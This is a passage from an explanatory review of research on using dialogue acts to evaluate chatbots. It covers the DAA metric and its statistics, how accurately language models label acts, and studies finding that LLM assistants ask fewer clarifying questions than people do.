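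An example from the paper shows that DAA can score a reply correctly for a doubtful reason. A user asks a chatbot for suggestions for the Thanksgiving holidays, and it replies, "Where would I get it?" With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reply gets 0.01 from DAA and 0.04 from the human raters, so both rate it as bad. But the paper's table labels the reply "signal-non-understanding", which is also the right label for "Sorry, what was that?", so a chatbot that had misheard and politely said so would have received the same 0.01.

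Earlier in that conversation, the user asks about plans for the weekend and the chatbot says, "No I don't have it." This is a statement after a yes/no question, and both DAA and the raters give it the top score of 1.00. DAA uses only the labels, so it would give 1.00 to any other statement in reply to that question, even one about a different subject. The chatbot then adds, "But I do have an answer to every question." This odd claim doesn't affect the score, which covers only the first utterance of each reply.

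### Why the classifier sees no context

Classifiers usually label acts more accurately when they can see earlier turns, but Chen and colleagues deliberately withheld them. A classifier that sees earlier turns learns which acts usually follow which in its training data, and uses this to choose labels. DAA is supposed to measure whether a chatbot's replies follow the usual order, so a classifier that assumes this order would interfere with the measurement. For example, it could label an evasive reply as an answer just because a question came before, and the reply would get a high score.

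Without context, the classifier will mislabel some replies, including many instances of "Yeah". Chen and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the same classifier labels the human conversations and makes the same mistakes there. If it labels human yes-answers as backchannels, backchannels will appear to be a common response to questions, and a chatbot that answers "Yeah" will still get a reasonable score. The drawback is that a chatbot that acknowledges a question with "uh-huh" without answering it will also get a reasonable score.

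They also report that the classifier's accuracy had little influence on how well DAA matched human ratings. But the eight classifiers they compared were all between about 75% and 76% accurate, so we can't tell from this what would happen with a much better or much worse one.

### What the test with six systems shows

To test DAA, Chen and colleagues collected 50 conversations from each of five chatbots (Blender, Cleverbot, Jabberwacky, Meena and Mitsuku) and 50 from a human. Seven people rated the appropriateness of all 2,716 replies from 0 to 4. The raters saw each reply with only the utterance before it, so they couldn't tell when a chatbot contradicted itself or repeated a question. DAA can't detect these faults either, so the test left out many of the faults that the method would miss.

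The table shows correlations with the human ratings. FED and C-PMI are earlier automatic methods.

| Method | Single replies | Whole conversations | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAA | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| FED | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| C-PMI | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

DAA does best in every column, although the comparison favours it somewhat because the other two methods measure whether a reply's meaning fits, not whether its act does. For single replies, a correlation of 0.22 means DAA accounts for only about 5% of the variance in the ratings. Some of the remaining variance may come from disagreement between raters. The paper reports a correlation of 0.96 between each rater and the average of the others for the systems' overall scores, but this doesn't show how well raters agreed about single replies.

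A method can be poor at judging individual replies but good at ranking systems. In a hypothetical example, a detector flags half of all bad replies and a fifth of all good ones, and it examines 1,000 replies from each of two chatbots.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 100 | 400 |
| Bad replies flagged | 50 | 200 |
| Good replies flagged | 180 | 120 |
| Total flagged | 230 | 320 |

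The detector ranks the chatbots correctly, because it flags more of B's replies. But a designer trying to repair chatbot A would find that 180 of the 230 flagged replies were fine and that the detector had missed half of the bad ones.

The system-level correlation of 0.89 is uncertain because it comes from only six systems, and the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.99. One of the six was a person, and the chatbots ranged from old web programs to neural networks from large companies. Systems that differ this much are relatively easy to rank. A developer is more likely to compare two versions of the same chatbot, and the test provides no evidence that DAA would rank those correctly.

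The paper also reports a system-level correlation of 0.99. This is the best of 32 results, one for each pairing of eight classifiers with four collections of human conversations. The worst was 0.75, and someone evaluating a new chatbot wouldn't know in advance which pairing would work best. Even the best pairing had a rank correlation of 0.94, which with six systems means it swapped two adjacent systems in the ranking.

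DAA generally matched the ratings better when the transitions came from everyday chat (DailyDialog and PersonaChat) than when they came from Reddit or film scripts. Chen and colleagues recommend using human conversations from the chatbot's own field, for example healthcare conversations for a healthcare chatbot. That is sensible, but chatbots sometimes need to say things that people rarely say to each other, such as that they aren't connected to the lights.

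### Acts and coherence

Several researchers have used acts to measure coherence, which here means how well a turn makes sense as a continuation of the conversation. In *Is this Dialogue Coherent?* (Cervone and Riccardi, 2020), crowd workers read the beginnings of 1,000 stretches of Switchboard conversation and rated seven possible next turns for each, from 1 (not coherent) to 3 (coherent). The real next turn averaged 2.6, the three turns from later in the same conversation averaged 1.8, and the three from other conversations averaged 1.4.

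Cervone and Riccardi then tried to predict the ratings from the acts in each candidate turn and from its entities, the people and things it mentioned. Acts alone explained 29% of the variance in the ratings, entities alone 26%, and both together 41%, after adjusting for the number of predictors. The two evidently complement each other, as expected if acts show what a reply does and entities give some idea of its topic.

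The act measures recorded only which acts the candidate contained, not the act before it, so it's surprising that they explained so much. They probably did so because most of the candidates were random turns. "Uh-huh" fits almost anywhere, while a random statement will usually be about the wrong thing, and acknowledgements raised the predicted rating while statements lowered it. A real chatbot's replies are not random turns, so the same weights could unfairly favour a chatbot that only says "uh-huh".

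They also trained neural networks to pick out real next turns, then tested them on the workers' ratings. When two candidates had different ratings, a network using only the sequence of acts ranked the better one higher 56% of the time, and the best network using both acts and entities did so 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These networks took the preceding acts as input, but they were trained to separate real turns from random ones, which only partly prepared them to judge degrees of coherence.

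Mesgar, Bücker and Gurevych (2019), in *Dialogue Coherence Assessment Without Explicit Dialogue Act Labels*, damaged conversations in various ways and compared how well different methods identified the original when given both versions. One method used only pairs of consecutive dialogue acts.

| Damage | Switchboard, acts only | DailyDialog, acts only |
|---|---|---|
| All utterances in random order | 99.7% | 68.2% |
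| One utterance replaced with one from another conversation | 63.5% | 61.9% |

Shuffling a Switchboard conversation reorders nearly 200 utterances with 42 possible labels, so the order of acts provides plenty of evidence of the change. Shuffling a DailyDialog conversation provides much less, because it has about eight utterances and four possible labels. Replacing one utterance is closer to what happens when a chatbot gives an irrelevant reply, but using acts to detect the replacement was little better than guessing in both collections. A random statement from another conversation often replaces another statement, which leaves the sequence of acts unchanged.

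The paper's own method uses act labels only during training. A neural network learns both to label acts and to judge coherence from a shared internal representation of each utterance. Once trained, it takes only the words as input. On DailyDialog it picked the original dialogue over a copy with one utterance changed 83.0% of the time. An otherwise identical network trained without act labels did so 81.9% of the time, so most of the accuracy there came from the words. The labels helped more on Switchboard, raising accuracy from 53.6% to 58.7%, although neither result is good. Mesgar and colleagues used no human ratings and left comparison with them for future work.

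### How much the preceding act restricts the reply

Some acts allow few suitable replies. "Thank you" mostly calls for some version of "you're welcome", while "How was your holiday?" can be answered in many ways. Stasaski and Hearst (2023) measured this difference in *Pragmatically Appropriate Diversity for Dialogue Evaluation*, the paper from which Chen and colleagues took their idea of appropriateness. They used 9,192 short conversations, each with five different human replies. A program judged whether the replies in each set contradicted one another, which raised the diversity score, or implied one another, which lowered it.

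Replies to yes/no questions and open questions were the most varied, and replies to thanks and closings the least. Part of the high score for yes/no questions comes from the method, since "yes" and "no" contradict each other by definition. But 28 creative writers broadly confirmed the pattern when they judged how far different conversations inspired varied replies. They gave high ratings to conversations ending in a question and low ones to those ending in thanks or a goodbye. (One writer gave every conversation the maximum, on the grounds that creative options are unlimited.)

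Stasaski and Hearst conclude that evaluators should expect more variety after some acts than others. A chatbot that always gives the same reply to open questions is probably doing badly, but the same repetition may be fine in reply to thanks. The study used only human replies, so it doesn't show how chatbots compare.

Their measure concerns what replies say, whereas DAA concerns which acts they perform, so replies to a yes/no question may contradict one another and still all be answers. But DAA has a similar problem with acts that allow several kinds of response. Suppose 85% of people respond to a greeting with a greeting, while responses to an opinion divide equally among agreeing, disagreeing, asking a question, offering another opinion and acknowledging it. A chatbot that returns a greeting scores 0.85, but it can score at most 0.2 after an opinion. Its overall score will then depend partly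 on how often its users express opinions.

An evaluator could correct for this by dividing each probability by the highest one possible after the same user act. Both replies would then score 1, but the request for clarification would still score low. If the most common response to the visitor's question has a probability of 0.6, "Which branch?" gets only 0.02 / 0.6, or about 0.03. To score it fairly, the evaluator would need to know whether the chatbot had enough information to answer, and the acts alone don't show that.

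## Can language models assign the labels reliably?

Counting or scoring dialogue acts requires a label for every reply. Training a classifier to assign those labels requires hand-labelled examples, but a language model can work from written instructions. Its reliability depends heavily on the labels. Models released in 2026 agree closely with people on some plainly defined acts, such as asking for a solution, but less on acts with vague boundaries. Agreement has been much lower with lists of around 50 labels, though most of that evidence comes from older or smaller models.

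### How a prompted model labels an act

A labelling prompt usually contains a list of acts with short definitions, a few worked examples, and the utterance to label. The prompt in *Do LLMs Understand Dialogues?* (Qamar, Tong and Huang, 2025) defined a backchannel, for example, as an utterance that "indicates the listener is paying attention", and followed the definitions with four worked examples. It then gave the utterance between markers, with the speakers' names and the ten utterances on either side, and the model had to return one label.

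Prompts differ most in how much of the conversation they include. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, the models received only the utterance and the list of acts. The prompt in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) adds the two preceding turns, because one of the acts is giving reasons in response to a challenge. In *LLM-Assisted Automated Deductive Coding of Dialogue Data*, Na and Feng (2025) included the entire discussion.

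*Automated Classification of Tutors' Dialogue Acts Using Generative AI* (He and Xu, 2025) tested how definitions and context affect models' ability to label tutors' replies as questions, hints, corrections or confirmations. Adding definitions raised GPT-3.5's average F1 from 0.46 to 0.69. The F1 for hints rose most, from 0.10 to 0.51, probably because the definition included answering a student's question, which few people would call a hint.

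With He and Xu's most detailed prompt, GPT-4 reached a kappa of 0.59 when given only the reply, 0.67 when also given the student's preceding turn, and 0.74 when given the tutor's turn before that as well. The test had only 80 replies, so the difference between the lowest and highest results is nine replies. He and Xu compared prompts on the same replies, so the best result is somewhat inflated. More context did not always help, since GPT-3.5's F1 with the same prompt fell from 0.76 to 0.60 when it was given the tutor's earlier turn as well as the student's.

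### Results with models of 2026

The board-game study used a panel of three models: Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model labelled every message that people typed to an AI assistant, and an act counted if at least two models chose it. On the first 60 messages checked, kappa against a researcher's labels was 0.77 overall and 0.56 for the label with the lowest agreement. In a second check, a researcher labelled 150 messages without seeing the panel's choices.

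| Act | Example | Kappa | Researcher's count | Panel's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting a solution | "What should I do now?" | 0.94 | 55 | 59 |
| Acknowledging | "Thank you" | 0.75 | 12 | 14 |
| Asking about a particular move | "Is column 3 good?" | 0.73 | 51 | 49 |
| Revealing a gap in knowledge | "are there any threats on the board?" | 0.65 | 32 | 19 |
| Thinking aloud | "If I go there, they can block my existing diagonal three" | 0.62 | 50 | 47 |
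| Metacomment | "I don't quite follow" | 0.47 | 21 | 10 |

The researcher, who labelled the first 65 messages twice in different orders, was not always consistent either. The two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.40 for thinking aloud and at least 0.84 for every other act. The low agreement on thinking aloud may therefore reflect an unclear definition as much as a weakness in the models. The researcher and the panel both saw only the words of each message, so their agreement does not show that the labels were right in context.

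A panel's majority vote can correct an unusual mistake by one model, but not a mistake that most of the models share. For thinking aloud, the three models agreed with one another at 0.81 in one game and 0.75 in the other, more than the panel agreed with the researcher. *ReviewMap* (2026) found the same pattern when two panels labelled comments from peer reviews. Kappa was 0.84 between the two panels, but 0.63 and 0.69 between the panels and the most common choice of five people. The five people agreed with one another at only 0.55, so the panels did fairly well on a task that people found difficult.

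The best result comes from *PEERMATHDIAL* (Yue, Mcglone and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5.4 to label schoolchildren's talk as they solved maths problems in groups. The same model had helped to draw up the 20 acts from the transcripts. Two education researchers reviewed 50 randomly chosen turns and accepted every label. But they saw the model's label and judged whether it was adequate, which is an easier standard to meet than choosing the same label independently. With no errors in 50 turns, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

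The two researchers also reviewed 50 turns on which GPT-5.4 had reported low confidence, and found 11 errors. Disagreement within a panel of models also suggests that a label may be wrong. In *ReviewMap*, the panel of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) matched the people's most common choice 96% of the time when the models all agreed, and 57% of the time otherwise. An evaluator with time to check only some labels could start with the uncertain ones, but would still need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

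### Long lists of labels

Qamar and colleagues tested models on 43 Switchboard labels and on 50 labels for the recorded meetings described earlier. They compared prompted models with much smaller ones that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled conversations from the same collections. The figures for the fine-tuned models come from an earlier study by a team that included Qamar and Huang.

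| Model | Method | Accuracy, Switchboard | Accuracy, meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn Modeling, under 160 million parameters | Fine-tuned | 81.0% | 67.0% |
| RoBERTa-base, about 125 million parameters | Fine-tuned | 72.2% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 70 billion parameters | Prompted | 40.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Prompted | 31.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4 | Prompted | – | 31.4% |

On Switchboard, GPT-3.5 did no better than a program that always guesses the most common label. The fine-tuned models also had trouble with rare labels. On the meetings, Turn Modeling's macro F1 was 39%, compared with 19% for Llama.

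These results may understate how well the prompted models understood the conversations. The fine-tuned models had learned from many examples how the annotators used each label, while the prompted models had mostly one-line definitions. "Yeah" could fit the labels for accepting a statement, acknowledging what someone said, and showing attention, so a person given only those definitions might also struggle to match the annotators' choices.

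Tone of voice helps to separate these three acts, but a transcript leaves it out. A version of GPT-4o that received both the recording and the transcript was right 41.8% of the time on the meetings, ten percentage points more than GPT-4 with the transcript alone. The models differ, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the sound.

All these prompted models date from 2024 or earlier, and Qamar and colleagues ran Llama in a compressed form to fit their hardware. In *Understanding Clinical Cognitive Dialogues Using Large Language Models*, Arumugam, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) used somewhat newer, medium-sized models on a similar task. They labelled 8,250 utterances from memory and reasoning assessments, using 56 acts based on the meeting labels. The best model without further training, Mistral3-24B, was right 45% of the time. Training Qwen3-30B on other kinds of dialogue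 and general instructions raised its accuracy from 44% to 48%. In a separate test on patients held out from training, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large reached 68%.

Many of the errors were between related acts. When models mislabelled an elaboration, they called it a plain statement 74% of the time, and when they mislabelled a defence or explanation, 69% of the time. An evaluator who needs only to separate questions from statements could therefore get much better results than these accuracy figures suggest. People also had trouble with the defence or explanation label, with a kappa of only 0.20, compared with 0.46 for the three annotators across all 56 labels.

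### Three tests of context

Qamar and colleagues suspected that the models were failing to follow the conversation, and tested this in three ways on the meetings.

In the first test, Llama had to label whether the speaker had just taken the floor, was continuing to hold it, or did not have it, as with a backchannel. Llama was right 72.7% of the time. A simple program was right 83.6% of the time by checking whether the same person had spoken last and whether the utterance was "huh" or "uhhuh". But the comparison favours the program, because its first rule was also the first rule the researchers used to calculate the correct answers from the act labels and the speakers' names.

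In the second test, Llama had to label each utterance as looking back to earlier talk, looking forward by shaping what came next, or doing neither. It was right 58.4% of the time, compared with 67.1% for a program that treated a short list of words such as "yeah" as looking back and almost everything else as looking forward. Llama chose "back" too often and recognised only 45% of the supposedly forward-looking utterances.

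Some of those utterances could reasonably count as looking back. In one meeting, someone offers to schedule ten people, and a colleague replies, "It's up to you." The reference answer is "forward" because annotators labelled the reply a statement. But they also marked it as the second part of an adjacency pair, so there was good reason to answer "back". DAMSL, the source of the distinction, would have let an annotator choose both.

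In the third test, Llama had to link an utterance in an adjacency pair to the pair's other utterances, choosing from the preceding ten. It chose exactly the right set 21% of the time, only slightly more often than a program that always chose the immediately preceding utterance (17%). Llama favoured nearby utterances and was less accurate on more distant ones.

Two graduate students with no training in the three tasks then did them all for three more meetings. In this version of the links test, people and models also had to recognise when an utterance had no link. The table shows agreement with the reference answers, measured by kappa.

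| Test | People | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4 | GPT-4o with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the floor | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Looking back or forward | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Links to earlier turns | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The kappas for links cover only whether an utterance had a link, not whether the link was correct. The models scored 0.03, barely better than chance. On the stricter measure of finding exactly the right set of links, people succeeded 79% of the time and the models 14% to 16%. A model this weak at finding links would be a poor choice for detecting unanswered questions.

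The people heard the recordings, worked through whole meetings, and had the original annotation guidelines for adjacency pairs, as well as a table showing which acts counted as looking back or forward. The models had short instructions and a few examples, and for links they saw only ten earlier utterances. These differences make it hard to know how much of the gap comes from ability, although the gap on links is very large.

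Cai and colleagues also found that GPT-4o had trouble getting both links and labels right. On transcripts of an in-person board game, its F1 for the two together was 0.18, compared with 0.66 for people. On typed messages from an online game, it was 0.27 against 0.69. Lack of audio cannot explain the second gap, because the annotators had only the chat log. GPT-4o did much better on labels alone (0.79 and 0.73) and on links alone (0.75 and 0.76). These separate scores would be misleading for an evaluator who wants to know which question each answer belongs to, because that requires both the link and the label to be right.

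### Do these mistakes cause the wrong labels?

Errors on all three tests were associated with errors in the act labels. Qamar and colleagues call this a strong correlation, based on a chi-square test, which checks whether two kinds of error occur together more often than chance would predict. But with thousands of utterances, even a weak association can easily be statistically significant. The largest chi-square value was 141.68, for looking back or forward. If it was calculated from all 15,064 utterances in the test set, it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.10. Llama would then have labelled about 35% of acts correctly when it got the direction right, and about 26% when it got the direction wrong.

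Even a strong association would not show that one mistake causes the other, because an ambiguous "yeah" might cause both. The reference answers for the first two tests also came from the act labels, so one questionable label could make a model appear wrong twice. A better experiment would be to give the model the correct answer to one of the tests and check whether its act labels improve.

The closest evidence comes from two fine-tuned classifiers, only one of which received information about changes of speaker. The classifier without this information scored 71% F1 on the floor test, compared with 84% for the other, but its accuracy on the act labels was 66.3%, compared with 67.0%. For these classifiers, at least, much worse floor tracking made little difference to label accuracy.

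### Why the results differ so much

The studies vary in several ways at once, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of any one of them.

| Study | Material | Acts | Who made the reference labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Xu | Written role-play between tutor and student | 4 | The person playing the tutor | Kappa 0.74 |
| Na and Feng | Transcribed talk in groups of three | 6 | Two researchers | Kappa 0.87 and 0.88 |
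| Board-game study | Typed messages to an assistant | 14 offered, 6 used | One researcher | Kappa 0.77 on 60 messages |
| Yue and colleagues | Transcribed talk in small groups | 20 | Two experts reviewing the model's labels | 50 of 50 accepted |
| Qamar and colleagues | Telephone calls; meetings | 43; 50 | Trained annotators | Accuracy 40%; 31% |
| Arumugam and colleagues | Transcribed clinical assessments | 56 | Three annotators and a clinical expert | Accuracy 45% |

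*Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that the number of labels matters, because it compares long and short lists on the same sentences. A language model and one of the researchers labelled 85 sentences with 51 possible acts, with a kappa of 0.53. When the researchers merged the acts into five broad classes, kappa rose to 0.88. Most of the disagreements were evidently between acts in the same class. As with the reduced ISO scheme, though, merging can remove a distinction an evaluator needs.

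Na and Feng's results show that language models can label utterances well even with several speakers and imperfect transcripts. Before labelling, GPT-4o rewrote each utterance to include missing context. For example, a student's "validate" became "I think validation is about applying." Three models then labelled each utterance five times, and a vote decided the final label. On the test data, the models' kappas with the two researchers were 0.87 and 0.88, compared with 0.95 between the researchers.

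If GPT-4o misunderstands an utterance when rewriting it, all three models may label the wrong meaning. The panel was also worse at labeling some acts than its overall accuracy suggests. On the data used to develop the method, accuracy was 94% but macro F1 was only 65%. The test data came from the same eight groups of students, so performance on a new group could be lower.

Most of these results are for English. On *TalkFa* (2026), a set of tests in Farsi, GPT-4.1 labelled 73.7% of dialogue acts correctly without worked examples.

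### How labelling errors distort a comparison

Evaluators often care more about how many times an act occurs than about each label, and errors can cancel out in a count. In the board-game study, the researcher found 50 messages of thinking aloud and the panel found 47, though they disagreed about many individual messages. But the panel found only 19 messages that revealed a gap in knowledge, compared with the researcher's 32. In *ReviewMap*, both panels assigned one label 75 times, compared with 51 for the people's most common choice.

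The size of this distortion depends on two rates. Suppose a model examines N replies, of which n are answers. It recognises a share R of the answers, and wrongly labels a share F of the other replies as answers. The count will be:

Observed answers = R × n + F × (N − n)

Suppose two chatbots each reply to 1,000 questions, and chatbot A answers 800 of them and chatbot B answers 700. The labelling model wrongly counts 20% of each chatbot's non-answers as answers.

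| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| True number of answers | 800 | 700 |
| Count if the model recognises 90% of both chatbots' answers | 720 + 40 = 760 | 630 + 60 = 690 |
| Count if it recognises 75% of A's answers and 90% of B's | 600 + 40 = 640 | 630 + 60 = 690 |

With equal error rates, A still leads, but by 70 answers instead of 100. If the model recognises A's answers less reliably than B's, perhaps because A writes less directly, B appears to be better. The model's accuracy across both chatbots would still be 81.5%, so an evaluator who checked only that figure could easily miss the problem.

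Unequal error rates are a realistic concern, since the Stanford team's trained classifier was much less accurate on the team's own chatbot than on the one that had supplied its training data. But moderate accuracy does not always distort a ranking. In *Latent-IM* (2026), a language model matched the most common choice of three people on 73.9% of items. *Latent-IM* used the model's labels to rank seven methods of generating replies by how often they produced the intended act, and that ranking correlated at 0.96 with one based on people's labels.

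An evaluator can correct the counts by hand-labelling a random sample of each chatbot's replies and estimating R and F separately:

True share of answers = (observed share − F) / (R − F)

For chatbot A in the last row of the table, this gives (0.64 − 0.20) / (0.75 − 0.20), or 0.80, which is the correct share. For chatbot B, it gives (0.69 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 0.70. The estimates of R and F will be uncertain, especially for rare acts, because a random sample may contain only a few examples of them. The correction fixes only the totals, so a designer looking for particular bad replies would still have to deal with individual labeling errors.

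## What do act labels show about language-model assistants?

Several studies have given a language model part of a real conversation and compared its next act with what a person did at that point. The models tend to answer where people would first ask a question. It is less clear whether asking fewer questions makes their replies worse. Most of this evidence comes from models released by 2024. The main findings about a recent model, GPT-5.5, concern what its users did.

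### Questions that people ask and models skip

People in conversation usually make sure they understand one another well enough to go on, which researchers call grounding. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) counts three acts that help with this. A clarification resolves a doubt about something already said, a follow-up asks for more on the same subject, and an acknowledgement such as "I see" signals understanding. Clarifications and follow-ups are both questions about earlier talk, so a labeller needs the context to tell them apart. One test is to put "OK" in front of the question, which will probably sound awkward if the question is a clarification.

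The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support chats, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 received the real conversation so far and wrote its own message. GPT-4 then labelled the human and machine messages, with a macro F1 of 0.89 against the researchers' labels. Kappa in the table measures whether GPT-3.5 and the person used an act at the same points.

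| Conversations | Act | People | GPT-3.5 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Follow-up | 27.9% | 10.8% | 0.12 |
| | Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 1.1% | 0.03 |
| | Clarification | 3.1% | 0% | 0 |
| English lessons | Follow-up | 12.0% | 11.6% | 0.17 |
| | Acknowledgement | 16.6% | 5.7% | 0.18 |
| | Clarification | 3.8% | 0.6% | 0.00 |
| Persuasion | Follow-up | 8.2% | 1.7% | 0.03 |
| | Acknowledgement | 6.1% | 1.8% | 0.26 |
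| | Clarification | 0.3% | 0% | 0 |

Shaikh and colleagues found that language models used 77.5% fewer grounding acts than people on average. In the English lessons, though, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did, but in different places (kappa 0.17).

People don't always choose the same act at the same point either. On the emotional support chats, kappa between people was 0.36 for follow-ups, 0.30 for acknowledgements and 0.48 for clarifications. These figures are a fairer target for a model than perfect agreement.

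Shaikh and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 to ask more questions and show more empathy. Its follow-ups in the support chats rose to 42.3% of messages, about 1.5 times the human supporters' rate, and kappa rose from 0.12 to 0.26. That is more than half the distance to the 0.36 that people reached, though the researchers consider the improvement in agreement minimal. Clarifications rose only from none to 1.2% of messages, and their kappa was slightly below zero, so they rarely came where the human supporter had asked for clarification.

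Training may explain why models ask so few questions. Developers often train a model on pairs of replies in which a person or another model has marked the better one. In one such collection, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. As Shaikh and colleagues trained the model Mistral 7B on these preferences, its agreement with the human supporters fell for all three acts. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters prefer a complete answer to a question because they judge one reply at a time, while the benefit of a question comes a turn later.

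### Users and assistants have different jobs

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared real users' conversations with OpenAI's models, taken from Bing Chat and the public WildChat collection, with MultiWOZ, in which a person plays an assistant that handles travel and restaurant bookings. GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels, with a macro F1 of 0.75 against the researchers' own labels. Many of the labels are context-defined, such as "reformulation", which repeats an earlier request in other words, and "overresponse", which provides more than the user reasonably asked for.

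They report that language models were three times less likely than humans to clarify and sixteen times less likely to follow up. But the humans in this comparison were the models' users, who clarified in 6% of their turns, compared with 2% for the models. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2% of their turns.

The comparison of follow-ups has a similar problem, because the label covers requests such as "Can you make it longer?", which a user has far more reason to make than an assistant. But users in MultiWOZ made only 1.7 times as many follow-ups as the human assistants, so the difference in roles probably doesn't explain all of the sixteenfold gap.

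The contrast is clearer between language models and people playing assistants. The models over-responded in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the people. Some of this difference could come from the tasks, since a hotel booking leaves less room for extra material than a request for a story. Shaikh and colleagues caution that differences between the collections make direct comparisons difficult.

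Models used acknowledgements too rarely in the 2023 study and too often in the 2025 study, but these findings may not conflict because the studies defined acknowledgements differently. The 2023 study counted only messages that did nothing except acknowledge, while the 2025 study also counted openings such as "I can help you write a story" in longer replies. An assistant that begins every answer this way would have no acknowledgements under the 2023 definition and one per turn under the 2025 definition.

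The users' acts are more direct evidence of trouble. Users corrected a misunderstanding (e.g. "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python") in 18% of their turns with the language models but only 3% of their turns with the human assistants. In WildChat, users began 10.7% of sessions by correcting or rewording a request from the previous 30 minutes.

Misunderstandings also tend to continue. In WildChat, 12% of users' first turns showed signs of a misunderstanding, compared with 30% of turns immediately after one that showed such signs. For Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding, but some requests may be difficult from beginning to end. Users also have less to correct in a first turn, because the assistant hasn't yet replied. Second turns that follow a trouble-free first turn would be a better baseline.

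The researchers then built a test, Rifts, from 1,740 opening requests. Models including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the right thing 96.1% of the time when no question was needed, but asked the expected kind of question only 2.2% of the time when one was. The researchers used a program's forecast of what the user would do next to decide which requests needed a question. That label is easy to accept for code pasted without any instruction, but debatable for requests such as "What causes tailbone pain?", where a short list of common causes might be just what the user wanted.

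### Does copying the expert's acts help?

In *The Behavior Gap*, Baidya, Das and Gao (2025) studied a wider range of acts in customer service. They used MultiWOZ, SpokenWOZ (a spoken collection of similar bookings), and 53 real customer-support conversations averaging 120 turns. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.3-70B each wrote the next reply from the real conversation so far. GPT-4o then labelled the acts in each reply, using the user's preceding turn as context. On two collections with existing labels, GPT-4o's labelling had F1 scores of 0.77 and 0.75.

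On the support conversations, the acts in GPT-4o's replies matched the human experts' with an F1 of 0.46. That score is hard to judge because nobody measured how well a second expert would have matched the first. Labelling errors probably lowered it too.

Baidya and colleagues also report that the gap widened as tasks became more complex, with a correlation of 0.963. Each correlation was calculated from only three tasks, and three unrelated points would produce one at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in six. The labels also changed between tasks, which could explain some of the apparent widening. The bookings had 10 labels, some specific to bookings, while the support conversations had 11 general ones based on the reduced ISO scheme.

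Their best evidence is an experiment in which they told GPT-4o which acts the human expert had used at each point, and had GPT-4o also rate the replies for coherence, specificity, effectiveness and likely user satisfaction. On the support conversations, this information raised the ratings by an average of 22.4%. Their other finding, that replies whose acts matched the expert's received higher ratings, is less convincing because some customers' problems may have been easier for both the expert and the model.

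Knowing the expert's next act may have helped because it contained part of the expert's solution. If that act was a question, it indicated that something was still missing. A useful control would have been to suggest other plausible acts and see whether the ratings rose as much. Having people rate the replies would also help, because the researchers checked the automatic ratings only by confirming that successful MultiWOZ conversations scored higher than unsuccessful ones.

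If the improvement is real, it came from choosing a suitable act at each point. A model could match the experts' overall act frequencies without choosing suitable acts.

### A comparison with strangers on the telephone

In *Dialogue Acts as a Lens on Human–LLM Interaction*, Maitra, French and von der Wense (2025) used Switchboard as the human standard. They gave Llama 2 and Mistral 7B 30 lines of a telephone conversation and told them to act as a human talking to a stranger and write the next line. They then labelled the results with Raheja and Tetreault's context-aware classifier.

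| Act | People | Llama 2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, non-opinion | 35.29% | 18.19% | 17.64% |
| Statement of opinion | 23.52% | 36.37% | 35.29% |
| Yes/no question | 18.47% | 27.24% | 29.41% |
| Backchannel | 11.76% | 13.63% | 11.76% |

In Maitra and colleagues' table, one model matches the human share of backchannels and the other exceeds it, although they write that the models underproduce them. Both models fall short of the 19% share in the full Switchboard corpus, but so do the human lines in the table.

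The percentages also seem to come from a very small sample. Mistral's are almost exactly 3/17, 6/17, 5/17 and 2/17, and Llama 2's are close to 4/22, 8/22, 6/22 and 3/22. This would be an odd coincidence if the table covered replies to all 1,000 transcripts in the study. If it covers only about 20 replies per model, one extra backchannel would change a model's backchannel share by about five percentage points.

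Both models date from 2023, and the researchers chose them because they were open and widely used, not because they were the latest. Even a large sample from a current model would not solve a more basic problem. The test measures how well a model imitates a stranger making small talk, but someone who asks an assistant to fix a spreadsheet probably doesn't want responses like "uh-huh".

### More checking questions, similar understanding

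*Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2025) tested whether getting a model to ask more questions helps. In the study, 277 people spent up to 15 minutes learning about black holes, sleep or the board game Quarto from Llama 3.1 70B. For some, the model was told only to explain the topic. For the others, it was also told to keep checking what the person understood and adapt its explanations.

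A program labelled the acts on both sides. With the longer instructions, the model's turns contained more checking questions and more tests of people's existing knowledge, and people contributed more information of their own. They also rated the model more collaborative (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.7). But they did not learn noticeably more. They correctly answered 74.6% of comprehension questions (75.1% in the other group) and 69.5% of questions about applying their knowledge (67.0% in the other group).

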